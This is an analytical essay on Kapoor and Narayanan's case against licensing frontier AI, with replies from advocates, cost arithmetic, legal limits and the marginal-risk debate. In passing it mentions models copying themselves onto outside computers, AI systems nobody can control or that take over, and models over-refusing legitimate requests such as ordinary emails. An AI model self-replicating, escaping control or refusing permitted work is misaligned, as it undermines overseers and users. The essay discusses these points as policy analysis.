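# Kapoor and Narayanan's argument that licensing frontier AI models is neither feasible nor effective

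## The licensing proposals of 2023 and the argument against them

A license for frontier AI would be a government permit that a developer must hold before training or releasing a frontier model, which is a general-purpose model that matches or exceeds the best ones of its time. In spring 2023 the best was GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March. Governments already license drugs, banks, aircraft and power plants, and that spring several prominent people told the US Senate that advanced AI needed similar treatment.

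On June 10, 2023, the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan responded to the licensing proposals in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, a short post in their newsletter AI Snake Oil (now AI as Normal Technology). Kapoor was then a doctoral student who had traced errors in scientific papers that rely on machine learning. Narayanan, a professor, first became known for showing that people can be identified from supposedly anonymous data sets. They argued that governments could not enforce a licensing rule for long, and that it would concentrate control of AI and might worsen several of its risks.

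### What the advocates proposed

Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, a research organization that does much of its work for the US military, called for "a licensing regime" at the Senate Armed Services Committee's hearing *The State of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applications* on April 19, 2023. He feared that AI would help people make cyberweapons and biological weapons, and that rivals would steal American models or download those that developers had published. Under his plan, the government could stop developers from freely sharing models above a certain size and capability, and could require security guarantees before anyone deployed them.

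Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, drew far more attention four weeks later. When Senator John Kennedy asked for specific reforms, Altman first proposed a new agency that would license work "above a certain scale of capabilities" and revoke the license of any developer that broke the safety rules, according to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-037*. He also wanted audits by independent experts and tests that a model must pass before release, for example of whether it can copy itself onto outside computers. Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that the models of 2023 did not need such an agency and that the license was for the much more powerful systems still to come.

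The other witnesses disagreed about the details. Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, favored a safety review before wide release, like the Food and Drug Administration's. Christina Montgomery of IBM opposed a new agency and wanted rules for particular uses of AI, though she allowed that some tools might need a license. Within ten days, OpenAI and Microsoft, its main backer, had published their own proposals. In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman and two colleagues proposed an international authority that could inspect the most powerful AI projects and restrict what they deploy. Microsoft's *Governing AI* (2023) endorsed a regulator that would license the training and deployment of highly capable models, as well as the data centers that run them.

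Nuclear power was the favorite comparison among supporters of licensing. Senator Lindsey Graham said that nobody can build a nuclear plant without a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and Altman agreed that AI tools should need a license too. OpenAI modeled its proposed international authority on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities around the world. These comparisons conflate two aims. A power-plant license is meant to make a legal activity safer, and any number of companies may hold one, whereas nuclear nonproliferation is meant to limit the number of states with nuclear weapons.

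Kapoor and Narayanan argued against nonproliferation, which in AI means any policy that limits how many actors can obtain powerful models. Examples include export controls on chips and bans on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. They treated licensing as a way to achieve nonproliferation, and described a world in which only license holders could build the best models.

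That description fits a development license, meaning permission to train a model. A deployment license is permission to release a trained model widely. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper that appeared a few weeks after the post, compares the deployment license to drug approval, which requires a company to test a drug before selling it. It compares the development license to the special certificate that experimental aircraft need before test flights in the United States. Development licenses are harder to enforce because outsiders cannot see a training run in a rented data center, whereas a company cannot hide that it is selling a model to millions of customers. Kapoor and Narayanan's doubts about enforcement therefore apply mostly to development licenses, and to deployment licenses chiefly when somebody puts a model's parameters online without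 permission.

Any license also needs a rule for which models it covers, and most advocates started from a compute threshold, which would apply the rule to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. This is attractive because a regulator can calculate the amount from the number of chips and the running time before anyone knows what the model can do. Altman called it the easiest method when Senator Jon Ossoff asked for a definition, but added that the threshold would have to change, and might have to be lowered as developers found more efficient algorithms. Altman preferred a threshold based on capabilities, such as the ability to manipulate people's beliefs or to help create new biological agents. Microsoft also considered compute an imperfect measure that was unlikely to last, but suggested starting with it.

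### The argument that governments could not enforce a license

The first half of the post, on feasibility, comes down to five premises and a conclusion:

1. People who intend harm will ignore a license requirement and train models anyway.
2. To catch them, a government has to watch the data centers where training takes place, for instance by making operators report customers who use more than a set amount of computing.
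3. The cost of training a model to a fixed level of capability keeps falling, because hardware gets cheaper and algorithms improve. The know-how is already widespread, and several organizations publish all their code and methods.
4. The watching must therefore reach smaller and smaller users of computing in more and more countries, which takes "increasingly draconian" surveillance and unprecedented international cooperation.
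5. A compute threshold may make the task easier at first, but unless every capable developer complies voluntarily, enforcement still requires extraordinary powers. Falling costs mean that it buys "a few years" at most.
6. Hence governments cannot enforce nonproliferation.

The advocates conceded much of this. OpenAI acknowledged that the cost of building superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, falls every year while the number of developers grows, and that stopping it would take "something like a global surveillance regime". Microsoft proposed almost the same reporting system that Kapoor and Narayanan describe, in which data centers would verify their customers, as banks do, and report computing use that looked like a large training run. Matheny wanted controls inside the chips themselves. But it is hard to call reports from a few cloud companies draconian. The word would fit only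 if reporting had to extend to small clusters of ordinary machines, and whether it would have to depends on how fast costs fall.

Kapoor and Narayanan offer two figures for this. One is the cost of training Falcon, an open-weight language model from Abu Dhabi that was among the most capable of its kind in June 2023. Its developers trained it on 384 Nvidia A100 chips (GPUs, the processors that do most AI computing) for 60 days, or 552,960 GPU-hours (384 × 60 × 24). At the rental price Kapoor and Narayanan give, $1.44 to $4.10 an hour, the training would cost between about $0.80 million and $2.27 million. Their estimate of less than $1 million holds only if the price is below about $1.81 an hour, near the bottom of that range. They point out that bulk buyers generally pay less, so the estimate may still be right, but it excludes salaries, data and failed training runs.

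A bigger difficulty is that Falcon was much less capable than GPT-4. Its price is evidence of what a good open-weight model cost in 2023, but the proposed license would have applied to frontier models. Microsoft said the Iowa data center where OpenAI developed GPT-4 had more than 10,000 GPUs, which is about 26 times as many as Falcon's developers used.

The other figure comes from computer vision. Kapoor and Narayanan write that training an image classifier to the same performance became 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) gives the same number, but for computation rather than price. Programs in 2019 needed one forty-fourth of the computation to match AlexNet, a landmark image-recognition network of 2012. Cheaper hardware reduced the cost by a further factor of about 11 over the same period, so Kapoor and Narayanan understate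 their own case. A 44-fold fall means the cost halves about every 15 months. With hardware included, the fall is about 484-fold, and the cost halves about every nine months.

The delay that a license provides depends on how fast costs fall. Let C be the cost of a capability today, and let c be the cost at which more actors can afford it than the government can police. If the cost halves every h months, the delay is h × log₂(C/c) months. For a capability that costs $100 million to train, the cost must halve about 6.6 times to reach $1 million. At the rate implied by the 44-fold figure, this takes about 8.5 years, which is longer than "a few" years. Progress has been faster for language models. Epoch AI estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a range of 5 to 14. The table gives the time that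 the $100 million capability takes to reach three lower prices.

| How fast the cost halves | To $10 million | To $1 million | To $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15.4 months (image classifiers, algorithms only) | 4.3 years | 8.5 years | 12.8 years |
| 9.4 months (image classifiers, algorithms and hardware) | 2.6 years | 5.2 years | 7.8 years |
| 8 months (Epoch AI's estimate for language models, algorithms only) | 2.2 years | 4.4 years | 6.6 years |
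| 6 months (Epoch AI's estimate, plus hardware that halves in cost every two years) | 1.7 years | 3.3 years | 5.0 years |

"A few years" is a fair description of the language-model rates, and roughly of any rate if the government can track only organizations with $10 million to spend. The table also suggests that stricter policing would gain little time for the effort. Each tenfold drop in price adds the same amount of time, about 20 months at the fastest rate, but the government would have to watch a rapidly growing number of organizations. Far more can spend $1 million than $10 million, and more again can spend $100,000. This is the strongest part of the feasibility argument, and it doesn't depend on the Falcon example, which is weak.

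The calculation assumes a fixed level of capability, but the frontier keeps moving. A threshold that rose with the frontier would still cover the leading developers, and the models that fell below it would have the capabilities of some years earlier. Whether that is tolerable depends on how much harm those older capabilities can still do and on what a society manages to do with the delay. Kapoor and Narayanan address neither point and treat a few years as self-evidently too little.

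Kapoor and Narayanan's starting premise, that malicious actors ignore licenses, also fits some threats better than others. Matheny told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the most likely danger was a weapon developed with a model stolen from the United States or built with American chips. Someone who steals a model does not need to train one, but a license that required OpenAI or Google to secure its models would help prevent the theft. It would do so even if criminals ignored licensing, because the government can find the companies it binds.

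### The argument that licensing could make the risks worse

The second half of the post would matter even if enforcement were easy. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A few big companies already stand to gain most from generative AI, by building it into their products (Google, Microsoft, Apple), selling access to models (OpenAI, Anthropic) or selling chips (Nvidia).
2. If only license holders may build frontier models, only a handful of companies will be able to do so, and concentration will increase.
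3. Experience in information security suggests that dealing with risks openly works better than relying on secrecy.
4. Concentration worsens five risks: security flaws that many applications share, uniform decisions, private control over acceptable speech, influence on users' opinions, and regulatory capture.
5. Hence licensing may worsen the risks of AI.

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that licensing would leave AI development to a handful of companies, but this follows only if the government caps the number of licenses or the conditions cost so much that smaller firms give up. They leave this premise unstated. Hundreds of millions of people hold driver's licenses, so a licensing requirement doesn't by itself keep numbers small. Altman told Senator Peter Welch that the burden should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, and that startups and open-source projects should have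 room to work. A licensing threshold would give that room to firms content to stay below it. But a startup that wanted to overtake the leaders would have to cross the threshold, and would face compliance costs just as it became a serious competitor.

In *Licensing AI is not the answer* (Brookings, 2024), Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission from 2013 to 2017, offers some evidence from experience with licensing. The commission oversees more than three million licenses to use the airwaves. Broadcast licenses originally came with duties of fairness and diversity, but the industry got those duties weakened or removed while license holders kept their protection from competitors. The parallel with AI is imperfect because radio frequencies are scarce and two stations cannot share one without interference. The number of AI developers has no similar limit, as Wheeler observes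 of open-source models.

Two of the five risks, shared security flaws and uniform decisions, come from monoculture, where many applications rely on the same model. An attacker who finds a flaw in that model can exploit it in every application. In hiring, one tool could reject the same person everywhere. If five employers each wrongly turn down a qualified candidate one time in five and judge independently, all five will turn the candidate down once in 3,125 cases, compared with once in five if they all use the same tool. But monoculture can also arise without licensing. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves note that thousands of applications already ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and employers in an open market may all buy the same cheap and popular product. Free downloads can have the same effect when many developers adapt one open-weight model. Licensing would make the problem worse to the extent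 that it removed alternatives people would have used.

Control over speech and influence over opinions also exist without licensing. Any company that runs a chatbot decides what the chatbot will refuse to discuss, and at the May hearing Marcus cited research in which opinionated language models changed their users' views. The more concentrated the market, the more this influence runs in one direction. If there are twenty popular chatbots, their biases may partly cancel out and a user who dislikes one can leave, but neither is assured if there are only three. Marcus, who supported a licensing agency, also worried about this and spoke of technocracy combined with oligarchy. Kapoor and Narayanan do not raise the possibility that the agency itself would use its power over licenses to shape what chatbots may say.

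Regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the companies it should restrain, is the concern most closely tied to licensing. Kapoor and Narayanan suggest that the lobbying for licenses was already an instance of it, and predict that if the lobbying succeeded, AI companies would be able to dismiss critics as uninformed outsiders. Marcus raised a similar concern in the U.S. Senate, warning of rules so burdensome that only big players could meet them. Senator Josh Hawley said that agencies usually end up controlled by the interests they regulate, and preferred to let injured people sue. Any regulator can be captured, but one that issues licenses could then keep competitors out altogether. Still, a company's request for regulation is weak evidence of capture, since a company that sincerely feared its own technology would also ask for it.

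Licenses could concentrate powerful AI even if they failed to keep it from spreading, because a license binds honest firms far more easily than dishonest ones. A university or a startup would obey the law and stay out, while a criminal group would not, so the rule could reduce legitimate competition and still fail to stop misuse. The post's claim about concentration holds only as long as the honest firms that stay out would otherwise have reached the frontier. In 2023 the cost of training already excluded most of them. Altman told Senator Cory Booker to expect a small number of companies at the leading edge in any case, and saw an advantage in having fewer to watch.

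As an alternative, Kapoor and Narayanan propose that a diverse group of academics, companies and nongovernmental organizations develop and evaluate the most advanced models. Evaluation by such a group is feasible, since it requires only access to a model and a modest amount of computing. It is less clear that the group could develop frontier models, and Kapoor and Narayanan do not explain who would pay for this. They grant that open-source AI has risks of its own and needs guardrails, and promise to offer ideas for these later. The post does not yet argue, as they later did, that policy should target harmful uses of AI instead of the models, or that safety is not a property of models. In the debate of spring 2023, Montgomery of IBM came closest to the view that policy should target harmful uses when she told the senators to regulate AI at the point where it "meets society".

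## How advocates of licensing replied

Few supporters of licensing replied directly to Kapoor and Narayanan. A blogger and several readers did so briefly in June 2023. The fullest defense of licensing, the white paper *Frontier AI Regulation*, does not mention their post, though it discusses many of the same points.

### Whether a license can be both unenforceable and stifling

The blogger objected that the post's two claims, that licensing can't be enforced and that it would stifle competition, can hardly both be true. A license requirement stifles competition only if it keeps developers away from the frontier, which means that the government is enforcing it. The blogger allowed that both claims could hold if the rule set other developers back, but not by enough to make anyone safer.

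That exception is broad, because a license requirement restrains honest firms much more than criminals or foreign militaries. A commenter compared this with opiates in the United States, where legal barriers have reduced the number of people who get opiates legally, and probably total consumption, but have also driven many people to buy illegally. The commenter expected computing power to be no easier to control than opiates if better algorithms cut the resources a powerful model needs by orders of magnitude.

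The comparison with opiates supports Kapoor and Narayanan's argument less than it seems to, because reducing total consumption is a benefit even if some people keep using them. Licensing might likewise stop a criminal who could only have used somebody else's published model, even if it did not stop a state with its own data centers. Thousands of chips running for months are also harder to hide than opiates.

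Both claims can also hold if control works for some years and then fails, but then the harms and benefits come in the same period. Suppose a government can keep unlicensed developers from the frontier for four years. Competition suffers during those years, but people who would misuse a frontier model also have a harder time getting one. Kapoor and Narayanan cannot count four years of concentration against licensing while assuming it provides no protection. They could answer that the incumbents would keep the customers and capital they had gained, although any defenses built in the meantime would last too.

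One reader disputed the claim that enforcement would take unprecedented cooperation. The reader pointed out that governments already work together against drugs and financial crime, and that they routinely monitor transactions of $10,000, far less than a frontier training run costs. This is good evidence that monitoring on such a scale is possible, but weaker evidence that it works, since money laundering continues. Even so, the reader opposed licensing and preferred a total ban.

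The blogger also complained that the post's points about concentration and security flaws do not address the reasons people fear extinction. Those people worry that a developer will build a system nobody can control, which a careful, law-abiding company could do by accident. If that is the danger, it matters little that criminals ignore licenses, and having few developers is an advantage. For example, if each developer independently had a 1% chance of such an accident every year, the yearly chance of at least one accident would be about 3% with three developers and 18% with twenty. The advantage shrinks if the remaining few race harder or all make the same mistake.

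None of the five risks that Kapoor and Narayanan list is an accident of this kind. AI as Normal Technology groups the Future of Life Institute's call for a six-month pause on training models bigger than GPT-4 with other attempts to forestall AI development. But that letter was an appeal to the leading laboratories, not a measure against criminals. The objection succeeds on this point, at least for readers who think such accidents are likely enough to plan for.

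### The case made in *Frontier AI Regulation*

Anderljung and colleagues start from three difficulties: dangerous capabilities can appear without warning, users find ways around a model's safeguards, and capabilities spread quickly. They present licensing as the strictest of several ways to get developers to follow safety standards, including voluntary certification and an authority that fines companies for violations. A license requires a company to show beforehand that it meets the standards, whereas a fine comes after a violation and does little to help if the harm is a pandemic.

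The advocates would reserve licensing for activities that might cause large-scale harm and that other rules cannot adequately control. They thought licensing the models of 2023 could impose burdens out of proportion to the risk. Decisions about release would depend on the danger found in testing. A chatbot that answers schoolchildren's biology questions would need no extra restrictions. An assistant that can help create vaccines, but also predict which pathogens would escape them, might be available only to users whose identity the developer had checked. The developer of a system that could design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture should keep it secure and unreleased, and consider deleting it.

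Development licenses are meant to address the harm a model can do before its release. Thieves may steal it, or an insider may leak it. Companies also give unreleased models to outside testers and their own staff, and some may never sell a model, using it only to create other products. To get a development license, a company might have to protect its models from theft, keep a register of safety incidents and assess the risks before each training run.

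The best precedent Anderljung and colleagues cite is the Federal Select Agent Program. It requires most people in the United States who possess certain dangerous pathogens or toxins to register with the government, pass security assessments and submit to inspections. Pathogens are a better comparison than power plants, because a thief needs only one small sample of a pathogen, or one copy of a model, to make more. But the program relies on a list of agents known to be dangerous, and regulators have no such list of models.

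The white paper acknowledges that its proposals rely partly on the assumption that highly capable models will continue to require large resources. If millions of actors could build them, it says, regulation might have to focus on how people use the models and on defenses against dangerous uses. Kapoor and Narayanan expected costs to fall that far, so the disagreement about feasibility is largely about how soon that will happen.

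Anderljung and colleagues also accept that licensing could centralize power in the companies that hold licenses. They suggest subsidies to help smaller developers comply, public support for access to low-risk systems, and powers to stop abuses of market dominance. They recommend guarding against regulatory capture by hiring more experts, consulting a wide range of interest groups, rotating officials between roles, and making them wait before joining companies they have regulated. In January 2024, Anderljung and colleagues predicted that the computing for a frontier model would soon cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so the rules would apply only to a handful of rich companies. They still thought the market might become more concentrated, and called for subsidized computing and antitrust enforcement.

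These remedies would probably do more to prevent regulatory capture than to reduce market concentration. Help with compliance does not pay for a training run, and antitrust law can punish a dominant company without producing a competitor. Kapoor and Narayanan could also point out that several contributors to the white paper worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, companies that would likely hold licenses.

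### What a delay is worth

A comparison by Anderljung and colleagues suggests why even a short delay can be useful. Security researchers who find a flaw in a program often keep it secret until its maker has had time to fix it, and developers might likewise hold back a dangerous model's weights until people can use it safely.

Pilz, Heim and Brown argued in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) that as the cost of a given AI capability falls, more people can afford it, but the richest developers can also do more with the money they already spend. A dangerous capability is therefore likely to appear first at a few companies, which gives everyone else some time to prepare. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues cite the paper in *From Principles to Rules* (2024) among work on keeping frontier AI regulation up to date.

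As an example with invented numbers, suppose that $1 million buys one unit of training today, and that the amount it buys doubles every year as chips and algorithms improve. A leading company spends $1 billion on its best model and a small group spends $10 million. Some dangerous capability requires 4,000 units of training.

| Years from now | Leading company | Small group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 units | 10 units |
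| 2 | 4,000 units (reaches the capability) | 40 units |
| 5 | 32,000 units | 320 units |
| about 8.6 | about 400,000 units | about 4,000 units (reaches the capability) |

The small group is about 6.6 years behind. If the amount doubled every six months instead, the gap would be 3.3 years. A government that learned of the capability from the leading company could use that time to build defenses, and the company's later, stronger models might help. For example, Anderljung and colleagues favor having firms that make DNA to order screen requests for dangerous sequences.

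In this example, though, the gap comes entirely from the difference in budgets, so it would exist without a license. A license can prevent the leading company from publishing the model or letting someone steal it, either of which would close the gap at once. When Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers in February 2023, users posted the weights on several websites within a week. The delay argument therefore supports rules on security and release much better than it supports limits on who may train a model.

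Followers may also catch up without spending as much as the leader. In March 2023 Stanford researchers spent less than $600 adapting LLaMA to imitate ChatGPT, using answers from one of OpenAI's models. Their version fell short of the original, but with shortcuts like this available, a 6.6-year delay seems optimistic. Any delay also helps only if someone uses the time to build the defenses.

### Doubts about the regulator's task

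Some scholars, who were not replying to Kapoor and Narayanan, doubt that licensing would work for reasons that have little to do with the cost of computing. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) examine the comparison with drugs that Gary Marcus had made in the Senate. Carpenter is a Harvard political scientist who wrote a history of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). They explain that the agency's power comes from combining required tests with a veto. Companies test more thoroughly than they otherwise would because the agency's decision depends on the results, and they behave well because they will need its approval for later drugs.

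Drug approval works because the product is well defined. A drug is a particular molecule, and it stays the same after approval. An AI model changes whenever somebody trains it further or connects it to new tools, and it is unclear how large a change should require a new approval. Regulators also know roughly what can go wrong with a drug. They can measure liver damage well, for instance, and estimate how often it occurs. With frontier AI, nobody can assign reliable probabilities to the worst outcomes, and there may be some that nobody has thought of. Carpenter and Ezell point out that regulators' stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

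Advocates of licensing are more hopeful about enforcement than Kapoor and Narayanan. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that the companies supplying it may notice, and a regulator can more easily oversee an industry with only a few firms. The market concentration that Kapoor and Narayanan fear would therefore make a license easier to enforce. But even the FDA struggles to get companies to keep their promises. Companies agreed to carry out 85 follow-up studies on drugs approved in 2008, but had completed only 26 of them five years later.

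Carpenter and Ezell do not conclude that licensing is impossible. When American drug regulation began in 1906, regulators could not veto most drugs, and the system took decades to develop into its present form. AI regulators might similarly start with lighter rules and learn from them, though Carpenter and Ezell admit this is a poor plan if a catastrophe comes early.

Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, ask whether an agency could run a licensing system. Safety tests are most useful when they resemble real use, as crash tests do, but a general-purpose model has no single use for a test to resemble. The agency would also need scarce technical staff, and its workload could grow quickly as small models matched the performance of larger ones. Speed is also a problem, because developers update AI models frequently, and in 2018 the FDA took a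 median of 10.1 months to review a standard drug application. The FDA has approved about 950 medical devices that use AI and is experimenting with approving some future updates in advance, but these devices have narrow uses, so the experience may not carry over to frontier models.

Guha and colleagues agree with Kapoor and Narayanan that licensing is easy to evade, especially abroad, and that it benefits incumbents. They cite an estimate that bringing a new drug to market costs a median of $1.1 billion. But studies of previously unregulated health occupations found that licensing improved the quality of care. *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023), a Stanford HAI policy brief on the same theme, favors reports of harmful incidents and independent audits under government oversight, which would inform the government without requiring a large new agency.

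Schuett and colleagues offer a partial answer to the lack of standards. They propose that a regulator start with broad principles, such as requiring frontier systems to be safe and secure, closely monitor how developers apply them, and write detailed rules as knowledge improves. This suits a regulator that does not yet know what to require, but it also gives officials wide discretion, which may be a legal weakness in the United States.

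### Constitutional limits

Requiring a license to release a model may restrict speech that the First Amendment protects. The United States used to require export licenses for encryption software, and in 1996 a federal district court sided with Daniel Bernstein, who argued that the requirement kept him from publishing and teaching an encryption program he had written. Mark and Scher (2025), who support restrictions on dangerous models, discuss such cases in *Governing AI R&D* and think a well-drafted licensing law would survive in court. They think the Constitution probably protects the algorithms that people write to train a model, since engineers read and discuss them, but not the model's weights, which are instructions to a machine. The Supreme Court has not ruled on either question.

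If a court treated a license as a restraint on speech, the law would need clear standards, prompt decisions and a right to go to court, and the government would have to justify each refusal. The broad principles that Schuett and colleagues recommend might not be clear enough. The burden of proof could also be a problem, because Anderljung and colleagues want companies to prove that the riskiest models are safe. These safeguards would be unnecessary if a court found that the law regulated only how developers release models, regardless of their output.

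That may be hard to show when a test checks whether a model will give instructions for making a biological weapon. A court might then ask whether the rule was narrowly drawn to serve a compelling interest. Mark and Scher think the government could win, because in 2010 the Supreme Court did not require proof of an imminent attack when it upheld a ban on training terrorist groups in peaceful dispute resolution. They are less sure that judges would accept a more speculative danger, such as losing control of an AI system.

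Advocates of licensing expect administrative law to be the biggest obstacle. Congress would have to pass a statute giving an agency the power to license models, and the agency's ordinary rulemaking procedures might be too slow to keep up with AI.

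## From licensing to misuse and open models, 2023 to 2025

Kapoor and Narayanan ended their licensing post by promising ideas about guardrails for open-source AI. Within two weeks, on June 21, 2023, they published them in their newsletter as *Three Ideas for Regulating Generative AI*, a summary of comments that they and three Stanford researchers had sent to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department. They repeated that licenses would concentrate AI development in a few hands, and proposed rules that would still let anyone build a model.

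First, they wanted the government to track the data, computing power and models that go into AI products, and the services that companies build on those models. Officials who found a flaw in one model could then trace every product that depended on it, much as the highway safety regulator traces a faulty batch of brakes. They could also see when a whole industry relied on a single model. Tracking would address monoculture more directly than opposing licenses does.

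They also wanted public evaluations of all major models, including closed ones, and a requirement that companies give outside researchers access. For open models they proposed four guardrails. Developers would have to evaluate a model openly before releasing it, and companies that built products with it would have to follow the safety and consumer laws of their industry. The government would fund research on open models and strengthen "attack surfaces", the places where misuse causes harm, such as social media for disinformation. The evaluation requirement comes close to a deployment license, except that a bad result would not block the release. They do not explain what should happen if an evaluation shows that a model is dangerous.

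Five days later, in *Generative AI companies must publish transparency reports*, Kapoor and Narayanan asked companies to disclose how often their products cause harm and how well their safeguards work. The harms they had in mind were bad medical or legal advice that users trust, malicious uses such as deepfakes, and harmful output that nobody requested, such as the nudes that the avatar app Lensa made from women's selfies. They thought companies could afford this because each would need to examine only a small sample of conversations.

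Sampling works for common harms. If one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, a random sample of 100,000 will contain about 100 harmful ones, enough to estimate the rate to within about 20%. But if a kind of misuse occurs once in ten million conversations, the same sample will almost certainly miss it, unless automatic filters pick out suspicious conversations first. The public would therefore learn more from the reports about bad medical advice than about the rare attempts at mass harm that supporters of licensing worried about. Nobody can count what people do with open models on their own machines, so Kapoor and Narayanan would have put the duty to report on the cloud services that run such models for customers.

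### The argument that safety is not a property of models

A deployment license assumes that a regulator can tell whether a model is safe to release. Kapoor and Narayanan challenged that assumption in March 2024, in *AI safety is not a model property*. Their earlier doubts about enforcement applied mainly to development licenses, but this argument also weakens the case for deployment licenses, because no test of a model can establish its safety if its safety depends on what people later do with it.

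Their main example is phishing. A criminal asks a language model for an email telling an employee that a project deadline is near and they must click a link. The text is the same as in an honest email. The harm comes from the page behind the link, which the criminal doesn't need to show the model. A model could reliably refuse to help with phishing only by refusing to write emails, which would also stop marketers and everyone else from using it for email.

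Better training may eventually prevent jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to break its rules, but this criminal doesn't need one. If developers try to block such misuse, their models will turn away innocent users and still help some criminals. Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that the main defenses should be placed where attacks arrive. Email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses, for example, work against phishing whether a person or a machine wrote the message.

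They extend the argument to disinformation and biological weapons. A propagandist could ask a truthful model to summarize real news stories and then add misleading context. A terrorist can find information about pathogens on the internet, and the harder tasks are getting materials, growing the pathogen and spreading it. Most of the questions that arise during those tasks are ordinary laboratory questions.

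The biological example is weaker than the email example. Even if most of the terrorist's questions are ordinary, a few may not be, and a model that refused those few could still hinder the terrorist. The company running the model can also review everything an account has asked. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this last point and consider it far easier to identify malicious users afterwards, from hundreds of requests and perhaps an actual attack, than to have a model judge each request. They would require anyone who hosts a model to monitor and report misuse. This gives closed models an advantage, because no host can monitor a copy that a criminal runs at home.

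The essay is mainly about misuse, and Kapoor and Narayanan think its argument applies less strongly to accidents, bias and other failures. They also allow exceptions for output that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children. They initially included sexual images of adults made without consent, but withdrew that exception when a reader pointed out that a model cannot determine whether the person consented. Developers can still block all nudity, because this inconveniences legitimate users much less than blocking all emails would.

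Given that correction, it is more useful to ask how much harm a refusal would prevent, and how much legitimate use it would sacrifice, than whether safety is a property of models. Refusal may well be justified for a small set of requests about pandemic pathogens. Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who had contributed to *Frontier AI Regulation*, replied along these lines in May 2024 in *AI safety is sometimes a model property*. O'Keefe argued that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the setting where people use it, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. The disagreement is narrower than the two titles suggest, since Kapoor and Narayanan do not consider refusal training useless. But it matters for licensing, because if developers can block even a few catastrophic uses within the model, a regulator can test whether they have done so.

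Kapoor and Narayanan also want models tested, but for a different purpose. They want experts to attack the newest models to learn what criminals will soon be able to do, for instance whether a model can carry out a whole cyberattack, from choosing a victim to covering its tracks. They argue that outsiders should lead this work, because a developer who showed that its own model was a good hacking tool would have to admit releasing it knowingly. A supporter of licensing could agree with all of this and still ask what should happen when the tests reveal a danger before the defenses are ready. Kapoor and Narayanan don't answer this in the essay, though they concede that defenses outside the model place a great burden on the rest of society, and that no law makes developers bear their share.

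### Marginal risk

If people can misuse any model, the danger of publishing one depends on its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond existing models and other tools, given the defenses already in place. Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and others had proposed this idea in a policy brief, according to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024). In February 2024, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues presented a fuller version in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. Its 25 authors included Narayanan and employees of Meta, GitHub and Hugging Face, companies that publish or host open models.

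The framework has six steps. The table shows how Kapoor and colleagues applied them to two kinds of misuse.

| Step | Automated search for software flaws | Sexual images of real people without consent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat | Hackers, from individuals to states, look for flaws to exploit | Individuals and online groups alter pictures of acquaintances or public figures |
| 2. Existing risk | Attackers already have automatic tools, and need only one flaw | Photoshop and face-swapping tools already exist; one Telegram bot made over 100,000 images |
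| 3. Existing defenses | Defenders can run the same tools first, reward people who report flaws, and layer their protections | Platforms can remove images, but the software is widespread |
| 4. Evidence of added risk | No known case of criminals succeeding with open models | Many real cases; users can adapt a model to depict a particular person, and others can then use it without expertise |
| 5. Ease of new defenses | Language models also help defenders find flaws and spot attacks | The models run on a phone or laptop, so containing them is not feasible, but authorities can act against specialized versions and against distribution |
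| 6. Assumptions | Defenders keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them; stronger models do not shift the balance toward attackers | People will go on misusing models already in circulation, however safe later ones are |
| Added risk in 2024 | Low | Substantial |

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that closed models offered little extra protection against criminals searching for software flaws, because a company can't easily tell a criminal's search from a security researcher's. They found that closed models gave more protection against the creation of sexual images, since users can remove the safeguards from an open model. They still did not recommend restricting general image models, which were already widely available. These conclusions were about the models of early 2024, and the hacking abilities that models had acquired by 2026 call the one about software flaws into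 question.

The paper also reviews seven earlier studies of misuse and finds that six omitted or only partly completed some of the steps. On their own, the studies therefore do not show that open models increase the danger, though, as Kapoor and colleagues point out, their warnings may still be right. Whether this is reassuring depends on who bears the burden of proof. Anderljung and colleagues want developers of the riskiest models to prove that release is safe, while under the marginal-risk framework policymakers ask for evidence of added harm before they restrict anything.

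Measuring each release against the previous ones can also hide a gradual increase. If each new open model made some kind of attack 5% more common, no single release would look alarming, yet after ten of them the attack would be 63% more common. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the framework also does not weigh risks against benefits, cannot deal with dangers that nobody has thought of, and leaves out scenarios in which AI systems take over.

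The paper treats market concentration more carefully than the licensing post does. Kapoor and colleagues expect open models to increase competition among the companies that build products, but not among suppliers of chips and computing power. They estimate that training Meta's open Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million in computing at early 2024 prices, which few startups could afford.

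### How far the arguments reached

Within a month, Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the machine-learning group fast.ai, drew on the licensing post in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), which credited Kapoor and Narayanan with the list of five risks from concentration and thanked both for conversations. Most of the essay is Howard's own case against *Frontier AI Regulation*. Howard argued that people can do much more with full access to a powerful model than through a restricted service, so licensing would give a few companies enormous power and everyone else a motive to steal it. Howard also expected enforcement to reach into homes, because volunteers could link their gaming computers to train a model together, but admitted that organizing this would be difficult.

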